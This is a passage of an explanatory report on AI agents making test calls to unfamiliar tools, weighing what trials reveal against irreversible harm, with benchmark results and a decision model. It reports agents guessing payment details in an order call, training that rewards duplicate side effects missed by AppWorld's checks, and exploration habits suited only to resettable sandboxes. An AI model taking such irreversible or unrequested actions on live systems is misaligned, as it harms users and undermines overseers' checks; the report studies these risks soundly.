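# Test calls to unfamiliar tools: how AI agents can explore without causing irreversible harm

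## What a test call is and why it poses a dilemma

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. It might search a database, edit files, send email or pay an invoice. Agents also meet unfamiliar tools, sometimes with documentation that omits what they most need to know. One remedy is a test call, which is a tool call an agent makes to learn how a tool behaves rather than to complete its task. For example, the agent might call the tool once on made-up data and read the result. Programmers explore unfamiliar software similarly, ideally on a copy where mistakes do no harm. But an agent may have access only to the live system, where a test call can irreversibly send, charge, delete or publish something.

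### How an agent calls a tool

A tool call is one request from an agent to an outside function, such as an API (an interface through which one program uses another), a shell command or a database query. The agent chooses the arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for developers who build on its Claude models, describes how a call proceeds. The developer's application gives the model a list of tool definitions, but not the code behind the tools. The model writes a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, the application (or, for some tools, Anthropic's servers) executes it, and the result goes back into the conversation for the model to read.

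*OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of badly documented tools, defines a tool as a name *n*, documentation *d*, parameters *p* and an executable function *e*. The model chooses its call based on the user's request and *n*, *d* and *p*. The system then computes the reply, *r* = *e*(args), and adds it to the model's context, which is the text the model can see. But a real tool can also change the world, so a fuller equation would be (*r*, *w′*) = *e*(args, *w*), where *w* and *w′* are the states of the world before and after the call. The agent sees *r*, but it learns about *w′* only what *r* describes. A side effect is any change that a call makes outside the agent's context, whether or not the reply describes it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) makes the same distinction between an agent's accumulated information, which a developer can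 always roll back by cutting text from the context, and the state of the world, which may stay changed.

Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which a server lists its tools and an agent's application calls them. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool definition contains a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the expected inputs, along with some optional fields. In the specification's running example, the agent sends the location "New York" to a tool named get_weather and gets back a temperature of 72°F and partly cloudy skies. If a call contains a mistake, such as a departure date in the past, the reply can include an error message that helps the model correct it. Trying get_weather is harmless because looking up the weather changes nothing.

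Suppose a user asks an agent to add forty people from a conference to a company's address book, which holds 412 entries. The agent finds a tool called sync_contacts, which it has never used. The tool's entire description is "Syncs contacts." Its only parameter is a list of contacts, each with a name and an email address. Before submitting the forty real contacts, the agent considers calling the tool on one invented contact, "Test Person", with a made-up address.

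Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)*, an older page for developers, uses a similarly brief description of a stock-price tool as its bad example, next to a better version that explains what the tool does, when to use it, what it returns and what its parameter means. Hallinan and colleagues name two reasons why real tools stay opaque. Some have behaviour that is easy to describe, but nobody has written it down, as in old company systems that run on the unwritten knowledge of staff. Others, such as search engines, are so complex that even their makers cannot predict every case. The problem with sync_contacts is of the first kind, because somebody knows whether it overwrites old entries but left that out of the description.

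### What the agent sees and what it does not

Test calls are useful because some facts about a tool appear only in its replies. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Tool Probing*, illustrate this with two file tools, open(path) and read(handle). The documentation does not show what a handle looks like, so an agent calls read with the file's name, fails, and may repeat the mistake on every later task. One trial would show that read needs the value that open returns. A test of sync_contacts could similarly show whether each contact also needs a phone number, whether the tool rejects duplicates, and whether it returns an identifier that later calls will require. The reply might even be "1 added, 412 removed", which would be the most useful thing to learn about the tool, but the agent would learn it only after the 412 contacts had been removed.

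In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) train models to make such trials. They treat each trial as an investigative step. The model forms a hypothesis about the tool, makes a call to test it and observes the result. Here, the hypothesis might be that sync_contacts adds new entries without changing old ones. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "tool trialing" more loosely in *ToolCompass*, for an agent that tries a plausible call, reads the error and revises. They argue that such trials waste effort on familiar tools but might be essential on unfamiliar ones. Some of these calls are sincere attempts at the task. Only the agent's purpose makes a call a test call, and the request doesn't include that purpose. The server receives it in the same form as any other request and executes it.

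So the test could do whatever a real call could do. Syncing two lists often means making them identical. If sync_contacts treats the list it receives as the master copy, a list of one invented person replaces the entire address book. The tool might email an invitation to each new contact, and a made-up address could belong to a real person. It might also start a paid subscription when the first contact is synced. In each case, the tool could return the same reply, "ok".

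*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) starts from this gap between what happens in the world and what the caller observes. Booking a flight is one step for the agent, but for the provider it is a chain of operations that the agent never sees. If that chain stalls and the call times out, the agent cannot tell whether the booking went through. Calling again risks a second booking, carrying on as if the call had worked risks having none, and requesting a refund risks a refund for a purchase that never took place. Test calls can create the same problem, since retrying sync_contacts after a timeout may send a second invitation.

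MCP lets servers declare a tool's effects through four optional hints, which cover whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether it deals with outside systems. In a post on these hints, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains that a missing hint defaults to the worst case, and that a server can falsely mark a tool read-only when it deletes files. Many tools have no hints. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), a survey of randomly chosen servers from the protocol's public list, 58.8% of 2,766 tools had none. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools and found that 26.0% had none, but a single publisher using a uniform template supplied 45% of their collection. Without that publisher, the share rises to 47.2%. The destructiveness hint has no meaning on a tool marked read-only, and only 12.9%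 of tools in the whole collection had a usable one.

The cautious default suits sync_contacts, but it also applies to a harmless lookup tool whose author skipped the hints, so it does not help an agent tell the two apart. Hints also do not always reach the model. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) report in *Small agents should know what their tools do* that the first models they trained received only each tool's name, description and parameters.

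### Degrees of reversibility

A later action can undo some side effects exactly, as when an agent deletes a file it has just created. Others allow only compensation, a further action that makes up for the effect without erasing it, such as a refund, an apology, or the cancellation of a ticket for a fee. Still others are final because no compensation repairs them, such as a message that its recipient has read or a secret that has leaked. An irreversible effect is one that no later action available to the agent or its users can undo. Strictly, that includes effects that allow only compensation, but the final ones are the serious worry. Zhai and colleagues trace the division back to sagas, a 1980s database technique that pairs the steps of a long transaction with compensating steps.

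*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing a change exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever acts must already have the authority to restore that state, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An export of the address book from before the test call would therefore allow an exact undo only if the agent is also permitted to import it and no invitation has gone out in the meantime.

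Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery on files and databases, and found that undoing an action can itself do damage. When another writer changed a file after the agent had, restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the later work in all eight trials. In SQLite, a small database program, dropping a table that the agent had created also destroyed a row that someone else had since added to it, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. Similarly, restoring Monday's backup of the address book on Thursday would delete the customers whom colleagues entered on Wednesday.

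The same authors sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers by reversibility. They judged that 333 have no effect on the outside world and that 115 have irreversible effects, which is more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. They drafted these labels with AI assistance. When one of them reviewed a sample of 148 tools, again with AI help, his ratings matched the draft on only 75, so the counts are rough. He chose a more serious class for 67 of the other 73, so the draft does not seem to overstate the risk.

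Researchers disagree about how to classify sending an email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Kovalenko and Redchych call it destructive, because the recipients have read the message, even though the mailbox has only gained an item. Waghmare and Sufi likewise put deliberate delivery to outsiders in their most serious class, whether or not someone can delete the stored copy. For test calls, the stricter view seems right, because a correction can change what recipients do next but does not undo what they have already done. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it, and the withdrawal does not undo the supplier's action.

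One test of sync_contacts could land anywhere on this scale.

| What the test call does | What anyone can do afterwards | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the invented contact | Delete the entry | Exact undo |
| Replaces the address book with a list of one | Import a full earlier copy, if there is one | Exact undo with a current copy, final without any |
| Starts a paid subscription | Cancel and request a refund | Compensation |
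| Emails an invitation to all 412 contacts | Send an apology | Final, since people have read it |
| Uploads the address book to an outside company | Ask the company to delete it | Final |

### The dilemma and the four choices

Without a trial, the agent has to guess what sync_contacts does, with forty real people on its list. But running a trial also means acting on a guess. If the agent already knew that the tool only adds entries, the trial would be safe but would teach it little. A trial is therefore most useful when the agent is least able to predict what the trial will do.

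Researchers who train agents to explore acknowledge the problem. Gao and colleagues warn that their models' tendency to try unknown tools may compromise safety where tools have side effects such as modifying data, and they call for guardrails or a sandbox. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) similarly warns that agents which get better at discovering tools and rules could also interact with their environments in unexpected ways. Mao and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming an isolated environment that resets between rounds of probing, which an agent with a live address book lacks unless someone has built one.

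At this point the agent has four choices. It can act, submitting the forty contacts and trusting the description. It can test the tool first with the invented contact. It can ask the user, or anyone else who may know the tool. Or it can leave the tool alone and report that the task is not done. Existing benchmarks cover some of these choices. When2Call, as Kovalenko and Redchych describe it, makes a model choose between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and declining. It has no separate option for a test call, which is motivated by caution but has effects like those of a real call.

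Asking the user whether the tool replaces existing entries might settle the matter, but the user may not know, and an agent that asks about every tool saves its user little work. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but this protects the address book only if the person can judge the call. Someone who sees the name sync_contacts and one innocuous contact has little more to go on than the agent has. Whether testing is better than the alternatives depends largely on the test's exposure, which is the share of a real call's expected harm that the test itself would cause, and its detection rate, which is the probability that it reveals a harmful tool as harmful.

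Developers can make a trial safer in several ways. A sandbox is an isolated place to run a call, where its effects cannot reach real systems unless someone releases them. A staging environment is a copy of a live system kept for trials, with its own data and credentials if its owners have separated it properly. A test account, offered by the service itself, is an account or mode that simulates actions or confines them to test data. A dry run checks or previews a request without carrying it out. If sync_contacts had a good dry run mode, the agent could learn that its list would replace 412 entries before any were replaced.

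## What agents learn by trying unfamiliar tools

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents that could try a tool first went on to use it much better than agents that had only its description. In all of these experiments, a bad trial wasted time but did little other harm, so the results are better evidence about the benefits of test calls than about the risks.

### Trying a tool and rewriting its description

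The three environments of OpaqueToolsBench (February 2026) cover both causes of opacity that Hallinan and colleagues name. The first, BFCL-Opaque, deals with missing documentation. It uses simple functions, such as fetching the weather or computing the area of a polygon, from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, an existing test of tool use. The researchers replaced each function's name with a label such as function_1 and deleted its documentation. In two easier versions, they restored either the description or the parameter names.

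The other two environments involve complex behaviour. In the chess environment, the agent picks a chess engine to consult at each turn instead of choosing moves itself. One set of engines contains specialists that each play well in one phase of the game and at random in the others, while another contains engines that differ only in strength. In BrowseComp Domains, the agent answers hard research questions with nine search tools, each covering a different part of a fixed document collection. The agent isn't told which part each tool covers.

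The researchers' method, ToolObserver, alternates between attempting a task and revising the tools' descriptions. The agent starts with whatever descriptions it has. A second model, the editor, then rewrites them based on the record of calls and replies, and the agent tries again. When many tasks share the same tools, as in chess, the editor works through the records in batches of ten, guided by the correct answers or a score. A final pass keeps only the patterns that recur across batches. When the tools are new at test time, as in BFCL-Opaque, the editor gets one task's calls and replies without the correct answer. The loop stops when the editor makes no further changes, or after ten rounds.

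The gains were largest on the simple functions. When OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were given descriptions but no parameter names, they at first called the functions repeatedly without arguments and solved nothing. ToolObserver raised accuracy to 86%, compared with 95% for full documentation. When the models had only the meaningless names, GPT-5 reached 80% after an average of 3.4 rounds of rewriting. Over the whole benchmark, ToolObserver beat the baseline by an average of 18.6%.

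Complex tools were harder to learn. GPT-5 picked the right chess specialist 40.1% of the time, up from 23.5%, compared with 64.4% when it had correct descriptions. When the engines differed in strength, it chose the best one 29.1% of the time, up from 24.9%, compared with 100% when it had correct descriptions. When the agent had a general search tool alongside the nine specialised ones, its accuracy on the research questions rose only from 21.8% to 22.1%.

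The chess descriptions also suggest that trials can teach an agent something false. The opening specialist plays strong moves in the opening and random moves afterwards, yet the editor recommended it for steadying bad or simplified positions, "especially endgames". Hallinan and colleagues present the learned descriptions as evidence that the method picks up nuances, and their example, the middlegame specialist, does support this. But an agent that wrote a similarly mistaken description of sync_contacts would become more confident without understanding the tool any better.

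### Exploring each tool in advance

*PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explores each tool separately, before any task. A model tries different arguments until a call succeeds, looks at the output, and only then writes a question that the call would answer. It favours clear questions that the agent tends to get wrong. A model then rewrites the tool's documentation, using these questions as a test set, and keeps the versions that help the agent most.

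On the leaderboard's executable functions, this raised the average accuracy of a small LLaMA model from 85.9% to 92.9%, and that of GPT-4o from 92.4% to 94.9%. The researchers also repeated the test after deleting about half of the parameter descriptions. With Play2Prompt, two of the four models then scored slightly higher than they had with full documentation and no trials, and the other two came within 1.4 points. For these functions, trials therefore roughly made up for the missing descriptions.

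Play2Prompt did less well on OpaqueToolsBench. With only the meaningless names, GPT-5 reached 44% using Play2Prompt and 80% using ToolObserver. Play2Prompt also used about 1.7 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to explore hundreds of tools, most of which were irrelevant to the task. Across the versions of BFCL-Opaque, it used 3.5 to 7.5 times as many tokens as ToolObserver. Hallinan and colleagues add that testing tools in isolation misses dependencies between them.

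The comparison could be different on a live system. Play2Prompt makes many more calls than ToolObserver, but it could make them with invented data. Each of ToolObserver's calls is a sincere attempt at the user's task. Given sync_contacts, ToolObserver would submit the forty real contacts in the first round and learn from the reply. Its instructions for BFCL-Opaque also forbid the agent to refuse a tool call, on the grounds that "it is better to experiment than to fail to respond". The agent can therefore only act or test, which are two of the four choices otherwise open to it with an unfamiliar tool.

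### Training agents to make better trials

Both of these methods improve the text that an agent reads, while ToolCompass (September 2026) trains the agent itself. Fang and colleagues, who are not the Play2Prompt team, wanted agents to waste fewer trials without losing the useful ones.

Fang and colleagues worked mainly in AppWorld, which *ProST* (2025) describes as a simulation of nine everyday applications, including versions of Amazon, Gmail and Venmo, with data on around 100 users. A task counts as solved if the final state of the databases passes a set of checks. They used no training tasks that required Amazon or Gmail, then tested agents on 417 tasks that needed at least one of the two. The agents could look up specifications for both applications, so the tools were new to them but documented, unlike those in OpaqueToolsBench.

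Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train such agents. The agent attempts the same task several times, six in this case, and training makes it more likely to repeat its actions from attempts that scored above the group's average. Every call in an attempt gets the same credit. If an agent checks an irrelevant browsing history three times and then completes the right purchase, training reinforces the checks along with the purchase, so rewarding final success does little to remove wasteful trials.

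One remedy is to grade each call separately. A method called MatchTIR does this by comparing an agent's calls with a reference solution. According to *HiDiffTIR* (2026), one version pairs each call with at most one call in the reference and rewards only the paired calls. But a reference solution shows how to do the task when one already knows the tools, so a call made to find out how a tool works may have no match in the reference and get no reward.

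The results fit this account. On applications that the agents knew from training, the model Qwen3.5-9B solved 75.60% of tasks after MatchTIR training and 70.83% after GRPO. On unfamiliar applications, GRPO did better, with 61.15% against 58.27% for MatchTIR. MatchTIR's agents made fewer calls there, about 21 per task compared with 32 for GRPO's. This does not prove that the missing trials caused the failures, since the two methods differ in other ways. In both examples that Fang and colleagues print, the MatchTIR agent also stopped before the last required step.

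ToolCompass changes how the model represents tools internally, without changing the reward. After ordinary GRPO training, the model's representations of calls cluster by application, so a search on Amazon is represented more like a payment on Amazon than like a search on Spotify. To group calls by what they do instead, Fang and colleagues had a language model sort AppWorld's 463 ordinary functions into 14 classes, such as searching, sending, deleting and moving money, and three people checked the labels. Training uses labels only for the tools that appear in it, so the agent gets no hints about Amazon or Gmail.

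During training, the method takes the model's internal state at the end of each call and converts it into a vector *z* of length 1. Each class *k* has a prototype *μₖ*, also of length 1, which is a running average of the directions in which that class's calls point. The probability that a call belongs to class *k* is

p(*k* | *z*) = exp(*μₖ* · *z* / *τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*μⱼ* · *z* / *τ*),

where the sum runs over all classes. The product *μₖ* · *z* is largest when the two vectors point the same way, and a smaller *τ* makes the probabilities more sensitive to the difference. Training raises the probability of the correct class, which draws searches in different applications together. A further term pushes each class away from the prototypes of the others. The method adds both terms to the usual GRPO objective with a small weight, and drops the prototypes once training is over. It never penalises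 trials. The idea is that an agent in an unfamiliar shop will go to the search function, as it did in the music application, before working through unrelated ones.

On the unfamiliar applications, ToolCompass raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 61.15% to 70.02%. Fang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the calls. In that classification, ToolCompass agents made 12.6 useful trials and 4.1 unproductive ones per task, compared with 10.5 and 12.8 for GRPO agents. MatchTIR agents made only 4.2 useful trials. The classifier agreed with human reviewers on 86% of 200 sampled calls, so these counts are approximate, but the differences are large.

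It is less clear how much of the gain comes from ToolCompass in particular. LOOP, an existing training method that also rewards final success, reached 67.15%, within three points of ToolCompass, and results varied by one to two points between training runs. ToolMaster, Gao and colleagues' method for training models to make trials, reached only 61.87% in the same comparison, so teaching an agent to try things does not guarantee a gain. Still, useful trials made up almost half of the calls by the most successful agents, which suggests that even good agents need them.

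### Exploring without a task

*Look Before You Leap* (May 2026) treats exploration as a separate skill, defined as gathering information about an environment without being given a task. The researchers put an agent into one of three text-based simulations: a household (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (ScienceWorld) or a crafting game (TextCraft). The agent explores for up to 100 steps and then writes a summary of what it found. In a procedure called Explore-then-Act, an agent receives this summary along with a task.

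Coverage measures how much an agent explores. It is *m*/*M*, where *M* is the number of checkpoints and *m* is the number the agent discovers. The checkpoints are places, objects and actions that work, extracted from the simulation's own records. A program identifies the discovered checkpoints by matching text, so no model has to judge how well the agent explored.

By this measure, small models explored poorly, and training them on tasks made them worse at it. Qwen3-4B covered 28.5% of checkpoints on average before GRPO training on tasks and 18.8% after it. GPT-4.1 covered 49.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, covered 89.5%. Poor exploration could also lower task success. Qwen3-4B's success rate fell by 2.2 points when it attempted tasks with a summary from its own exploration, but rose by 8.6 points when the summary came from Claude Opus 4.5. More recent models may need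 less help than the small ones in this study.

The researchers then trained agents on five task attempts for every exploration session, and used coverage as the reward for exploring. Without a separate exploration phase, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 68.4% of the time when trained on tasks alone and 70.9% with the mixed training. Exploring first raised the mixed-training agent's success rate to 73.1%. For Qwen3-4B, the three rates were 73.9%, 77.2% and 79.5%. Agents trained only on tasks did slightly worse, on average, when they explored first. An exploration phase of only ten steps also lowered success in the household simulation, whichever agent explored.

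These gains are modest, and other measurements help to explain them. In failed attempts, 63.4% of actions were repeats for agents trained only on tasks, compared with 24.9% for agents also trained on exploration. The recovery rate after errors rose from zero to 20.1%. In one simulated bedroom, the agent trained only on tasks looked around once and declared itself finished. The agent also trained on exploration took 49 steps and found, among other things, that it could carry only one object at a time and had to open a drawer to see what was inside.

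### What a trial costs in these experiments

The cost of a trial in these studies is the effort of making it.

| Study | Where the trials take place | What limits or measures them |
|---|---|---|
| Hallinan and colleagues (ToolObserver) | Simple functions, simulated chess games, a fixed document collection | Tokens and rounds of rewriting |
| Fang and colleagues (Play2Prompt) | Simple functions, and web services with cached or simulated replies as a fallback | A fixed number of search steps |
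| Fang and colleagues (ToolCompass) | Mainly simulated applications | Turns, up to 40 per AppWorld task |
| *Look Before You Leap* | Simulated household, laboratory and crafting game | Steps, up to 100 per session |

In most of these settings, agents can do little damage. Searching a document collection doesn't alter it, and an agent can compute a polygon's area repeatedly without changing the result. Where actions do change something, as in AppWorld, researchers can reset the environment. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, reset AppWorld's databases before each run of an audit. GRPO relies on such resets because it compares several attempts at the same task from the same starting point. On a live address book, the second attempt would start with the changes made by the first.

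AppWorld comes closest to scoring lasting side effects, since its checks look at the final databases and can fail an agent for changes that nobody requested. To test how reliably they do so, Abrich took correct solutions to 48 tasks and repeated the last call meant to change data. The repeat left extra changes in 15 tasks, of which AppWorld's checks caught nine and missed six. In one missed case, the task was to request money from coworkers who had not paid their share of a dinner. The final request went out twice, and the run still passed.

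That gap also affects training. The dinner task is one of AppWorld's 90 training tasks, and Abrich shows that three published training methods would give the duplicate request full reward. Fang and colleagues also train on 90 AppWorld tasks and base their reward on the official checks, so ToolCompass probably has the same gap. Abrich chose his edits after reading the checks and tested only repeated calls in AppWorld, so his counts do not show how often side effects go unnoticed in general. His proposed fix, counting the new records, rejected all six duplicates.

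Even with perfect checks of the final state, all failures would count the same toward a success rate. An agent that gives up on a task scores the same as one that empties the address book, so an agent that expects to fail otherwise can't lower its score with a reckless trial.

In one ToolCompass example, the task was to buy a pair of earbuds with the cheaper gift-wrapping option. Before looking up the user's payment cards and addresses, the agent called the function that places an order, guessing card number 1 and address number 1. The simulation rejected both numbers, and the agent then looked up the right ones and completed the purchase. The classifier labelled the guess a useful trial, and in AppWorld it was, because the agent learned from the error message what to do next. In a real shop, the call would have been safe only if the guessed numbers were invalid. If they had belonged to an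 old card and a previous address, the call would have placed a real order with those details.

*Look Before You Leap* goes further and rewards execution directly. Its prompt instructs agents to record which actions are reversible, and to execute actions rather than assume how they behave. An agent can safely follow both instructions in a simulation, but on a live system, an agent that learns an action is irreversible by executing it has already caused the effect. The coverage score also encourages execution, because an action counts as discovered only after the agent has carried it out successfully. An agent that inferred from a description that an action was destructive, and therefore avoided it, would get no credit for discovering it.

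What agents learn about a tool in such environments may well apply to live systems. If sync_contacts requires a phone number for each contact, it does so whether the address book is real or a copy. But the habit of making trials may not suit live systems. Training in these environments favours as many trials as improve the final score, which in AppWorld was about a dozen useful ones per task. Where some trials spend money or send messages, the best number is presumably lower and depends on which tools the agent tries. Unless an agent is also good at judging the risk of its own trials, it may keep experimenting at a rate that made sense only because somebody could reset the databases.

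The measured gains also come from information in the tools' replies, such as error messages, required formats and search results. None of these studies measures how often a trial exposes a tool that does damage and then returns "ok", and high scores for learning a tool's parameters cannot be used to estimate that rate.

ToolCompass suggests one way to make exploration more selective. Its 14 classes separate functions that read or check information from those that send or delete things or move money. Agents now use these classes to find plausible tools to try, but an agent could also use them to hold back when it recognises an unfamiliar function as a kind of payment. Fang and colleagues did not test this, and holding back would improve AppWorld's success rate only if it also helped the agent finish the task.

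## Weighing what a test call reveals against what it may damage

A small decision model shows when a test call reveals enough to justify the risk of damage. The model is original to this report, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

### A model of one unfamiliar tool

Suppose an agent wants to make one real call to an unfamiliar tool. With probability *p* the tool is harmful, and the call causes a loss *L*. Otherwise, the call brings a benefit *B*. The agent can make a test call first, which costs *c* in time or money whether or not the tool is harmful. (Here *p* and *d* are probabilities, not a tool's parameters and documentation.)

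The test's exposure, *q*, is the share of a real call's expected harm that the test itself causes. It is 0 in a perfect sandbox and 1 if the test does everything a real call would do. The test's detection rate, *d*, is the probability that it reveals the harm if the tool is harmful. For simplicity, we assume that a harmless tool never looks harmful, and that the total loss is the sum of the losses from the test and from any later real call.

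An agent that acts at once has an expected value of

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*.

If the agent tests first and the tool is harmless, it sees no problem, makes the real call and gains *B*. If the tool is harmful, the test causes a loss of *qL*. With probability *d* the agent then notices the danger and stops. With probability 1 − *d* it notices nothing, makes the real call and loses a further *L*. Testing first is therefore worth

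(1 − *p*)*B* − *p*(*q* + 1 − *d*)*L* − *c*.

Refraining is worth 0. Testing is worth *p*(*d* − *q*)*L* − *c* more than acting, so it beats acting only if *p*(*d* − *q*)*L* is greater than *c*. However dangerous the tool is, this requires detection (*d*) to be greater than exposure (*q*).

Some tests of sync_contacts would fail this condition. If the tool replaces the address book and returns "1 added, 412 removed", the test reveals the harm (*d* = 1) but also causes all of it (*q* = 1), so the agent does no better than if it had submitted the forty real contacts. If the tool emails all 412 existing contacts and returns only "ok", *q* is still 1 but *d* is about 0. The real call will then email them all a second time.

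An agent can sometimes raise *d* without changing *q*. If it counts the entries in the address book before and after the test, it will notice the deletion even when the tool replies "ok", although counting entries would not reveal the emails.

### Worked numbers

Suppose adding the forty contacts saves $10 of someone's time, and a harmful call does $1,000 of damage. The agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the tool is harmful, and tests are free, so *p* = 0.05, *B* = 10, *L* = 1000 and *c* = 0. The table compares acting, refraining and three possible tests. The last column gives the probability of harm below which each choice would beat refraining.

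| Choice | *q* | *d* | Expected value | Beats refraining if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | – | – | −40.5 | 1.0% |
| Test in a faithful sandbox | 0 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 9.1% |
| Test with dummy input on the live system | 0.3 | 0.9 | −10.5 | 2.4% |
| Test safely but unfaithfully | 0 | 0.5 | −15.5 | 2.0% |
| Refrain | – | – | 0 | – |

A sandbox is faithful if the tool behaves in it much as it does in real use. A test on an empty address book, for example, can be unfaithful because a tool that deletes old entries has nothing to delete.

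All three tests are better than acting without one, because each detects more of the possible harm than it risks causing. But testing is better than refraining only if it brings the expected loss below the expected benefit, which is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Acting at once has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1000 = 50. A test removes a share *d* − *q* of that loss, so this share must exceed 81%. Only the faithful sandbox meets this threshold, removing 90%. The dummy input on the live system removes 60%, and the unfaithful test 50%.

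The live test and the unfaithful test fall short for different reasons. If the live test shows no problem, the probability that the tool is harmful drops from 5% to about 0.5%, which is low enough to go ahead. But the test causes an expected $15 of damage, which is more than the job is worth.

The unfaithful test does no damage but provides little information. A clean result lowers the probability of harm only to 2.6%, while acting is worthwhile only below about 1%. An agent that reasoned correctly would still refrain after a clean result, for a value of 0. The value of −15.5 in the table applies if the agent instead proceeds after a clean result.

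The ranking changes when harm is less likely. If one such tool in 200 is harmful, acting at once is worth 4.95 and the live test 7.95, so an agent without a sandbox should test on the live system. Forbidding all live tests would give up that gain, but always requiring a test would do badly when the probability of harm is 5%.

### What information is worth

*Before Agents Decide* (2026), a paper on how agents gather evidence, draws on a distinction David Kirsh and Paul Maglio made in 1994. Epistemic actions uncover information or make it easier to use, while pragmatic actions directly advance a task. For example, turning a whole Rubik's Cube to see a hidden face is an epistemic action, because it reveals information without moving any piece relative to another. A test call is also meant to reveal information, but on a live system it can change the system's state as well.

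Decision analysis, the formal study of choices under uncertainty, has a standard way to value actions taken to gain information. Ronald Howard set it out in *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He imagines a clairvoyant who can reveal an unknown quantity. The clairvoyant's information is worth the expected profit with it minus the expected profit without it, and no real experiment on the same quantity can be worth more.

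In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, or its competitors' lowest bid, which could be anywhere from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own costs would add only 1/96, while knowing the lowest competing bid would add 27/96. The competing bid is only twice as uncertain as the costs, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much because the company can use it to decide whether and how to win. Knowing both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains.

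For sync_contacts, a clairvoyant would let the agent act only when the tool is harmless, which gives an expected value of $9.50. Without help, the agent's best choice is to refrain, which gives $0. No test of the tool can therefore be worth more than $9.50 for this one job, and the faithful sandbox is worth $4.50. In general, the upper limit is the smaller of *pL* and (1 − *p*)*B*. If the tool is very unlikely to be harmful, the agent would act anyway, so the clairvoyant would add little.

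The example also shows that learning about a tool is useful only if it can change the agent's decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), which introduces a test of how agents question people, similarly argues that a good agent finds the few facts that change its decision. A trial that reveals whether sync_contacts accepts phone numbers may help the agent format a call, but it does not help the agent decide whether to risk the address book.

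Information that takes no time or resources to get can't hurt a single decision maker who uses it correctly, because they can ignore it. This holds only if looking doesn't change the world. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether language models notice when looking does change it. The agents could read records and then travel back in time to make a change, but under one rule they could not change anything they had already seen. In one of the 60 invented worlds, a dance can happen only if a dragon head was on a van. An agent is sure to succeed if it reads a notice saying where to send the dancers and goes back to load the head. If it first looks at a photo that may show the head left behind, which it could then no longer change, its chance of success falls to 30%.

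In the 30 worlds with a record best left unread, DeepSeek Flash read it in 4% of attempts, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56%. Sonnet succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 91% for the best possible policy. In its replies, Sonnet mostly described reading the harmful record as a way to find out which change was needed. When Zhang attached a note to every record, warning that reading it could make some changes impossible, Sonnet read the harmful ones in only 1% of attempts. Time travel is very different from looking something up in a company address book, but an agent could easily make the same mistake with a test call by considering what it might learn and overlooking the effects of the call itself.

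### The value of waiting

Refraining from a test call often means only delaying it, not giving it up as assumed so far, and an agent that waits may learn more before it has to decide. Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, for decisions such as whether to clear a forest. The main papers are Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, which considers a ring road through the forests around Paris.

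A two-period example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. A town can clear a forest now or keep it for the time being. Clearing it now brings 10 in the first period. In the second period, the cleared land brings a net gain of 60 if the forest was ordinary, or a net loss of 40 if it would have proved valuable. The two cases are equally likely, and nobody can restore the forest.

Clearing now is worth 10 + ½ × 60 − ½ × 40 = 20 on average. If the town will learn nothing by the second period, waiting is worth only 10, since the town loses the first period's gain and then faces the same gamble. If research will reveal the forest's value by then, the town can wait, clear the forest only if it is ordinary, and expect ½ × 60 = 30. In that case it should wait, even though clearing at once has a positive expected value and the town is indifferent to risk.

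The prospect of learning raised the value of waiting from 10 to 30. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defines that difference, here 20, as the quasi-option value of keeping the forest. A planner who replaces the uncertain future with its average leaves this value out. Henry proved that such planners make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are neutral towards risk.

Waiting is not always right. If clearing the forest brought 25 in the first period, clearing now would be worth 35, more than waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, also points out that waiting gains nothing if it cannot resolve the uncertainty.

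Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, work through a partly hypothetical case based on a wild relative of corn discovered in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Future benefits average $3.111 billion from developing the plant's habitat and $0.763 billion from preserving it. Preservation still has an option value of $0.328 billion, so development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

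For an agent, waiting might mean leaving sync_contacts alone until its administrator returns tomorrow. In the case where one tool in 200 is harmful, a live test is worth $7.95. If the administrator is certain to know the answer and a day's delay costs $1, waiting is worth $9.95 − $1 = $8.95. Waiting a day is then better than the live test, which was already better than acting or giving up.

### When only acting brings the information

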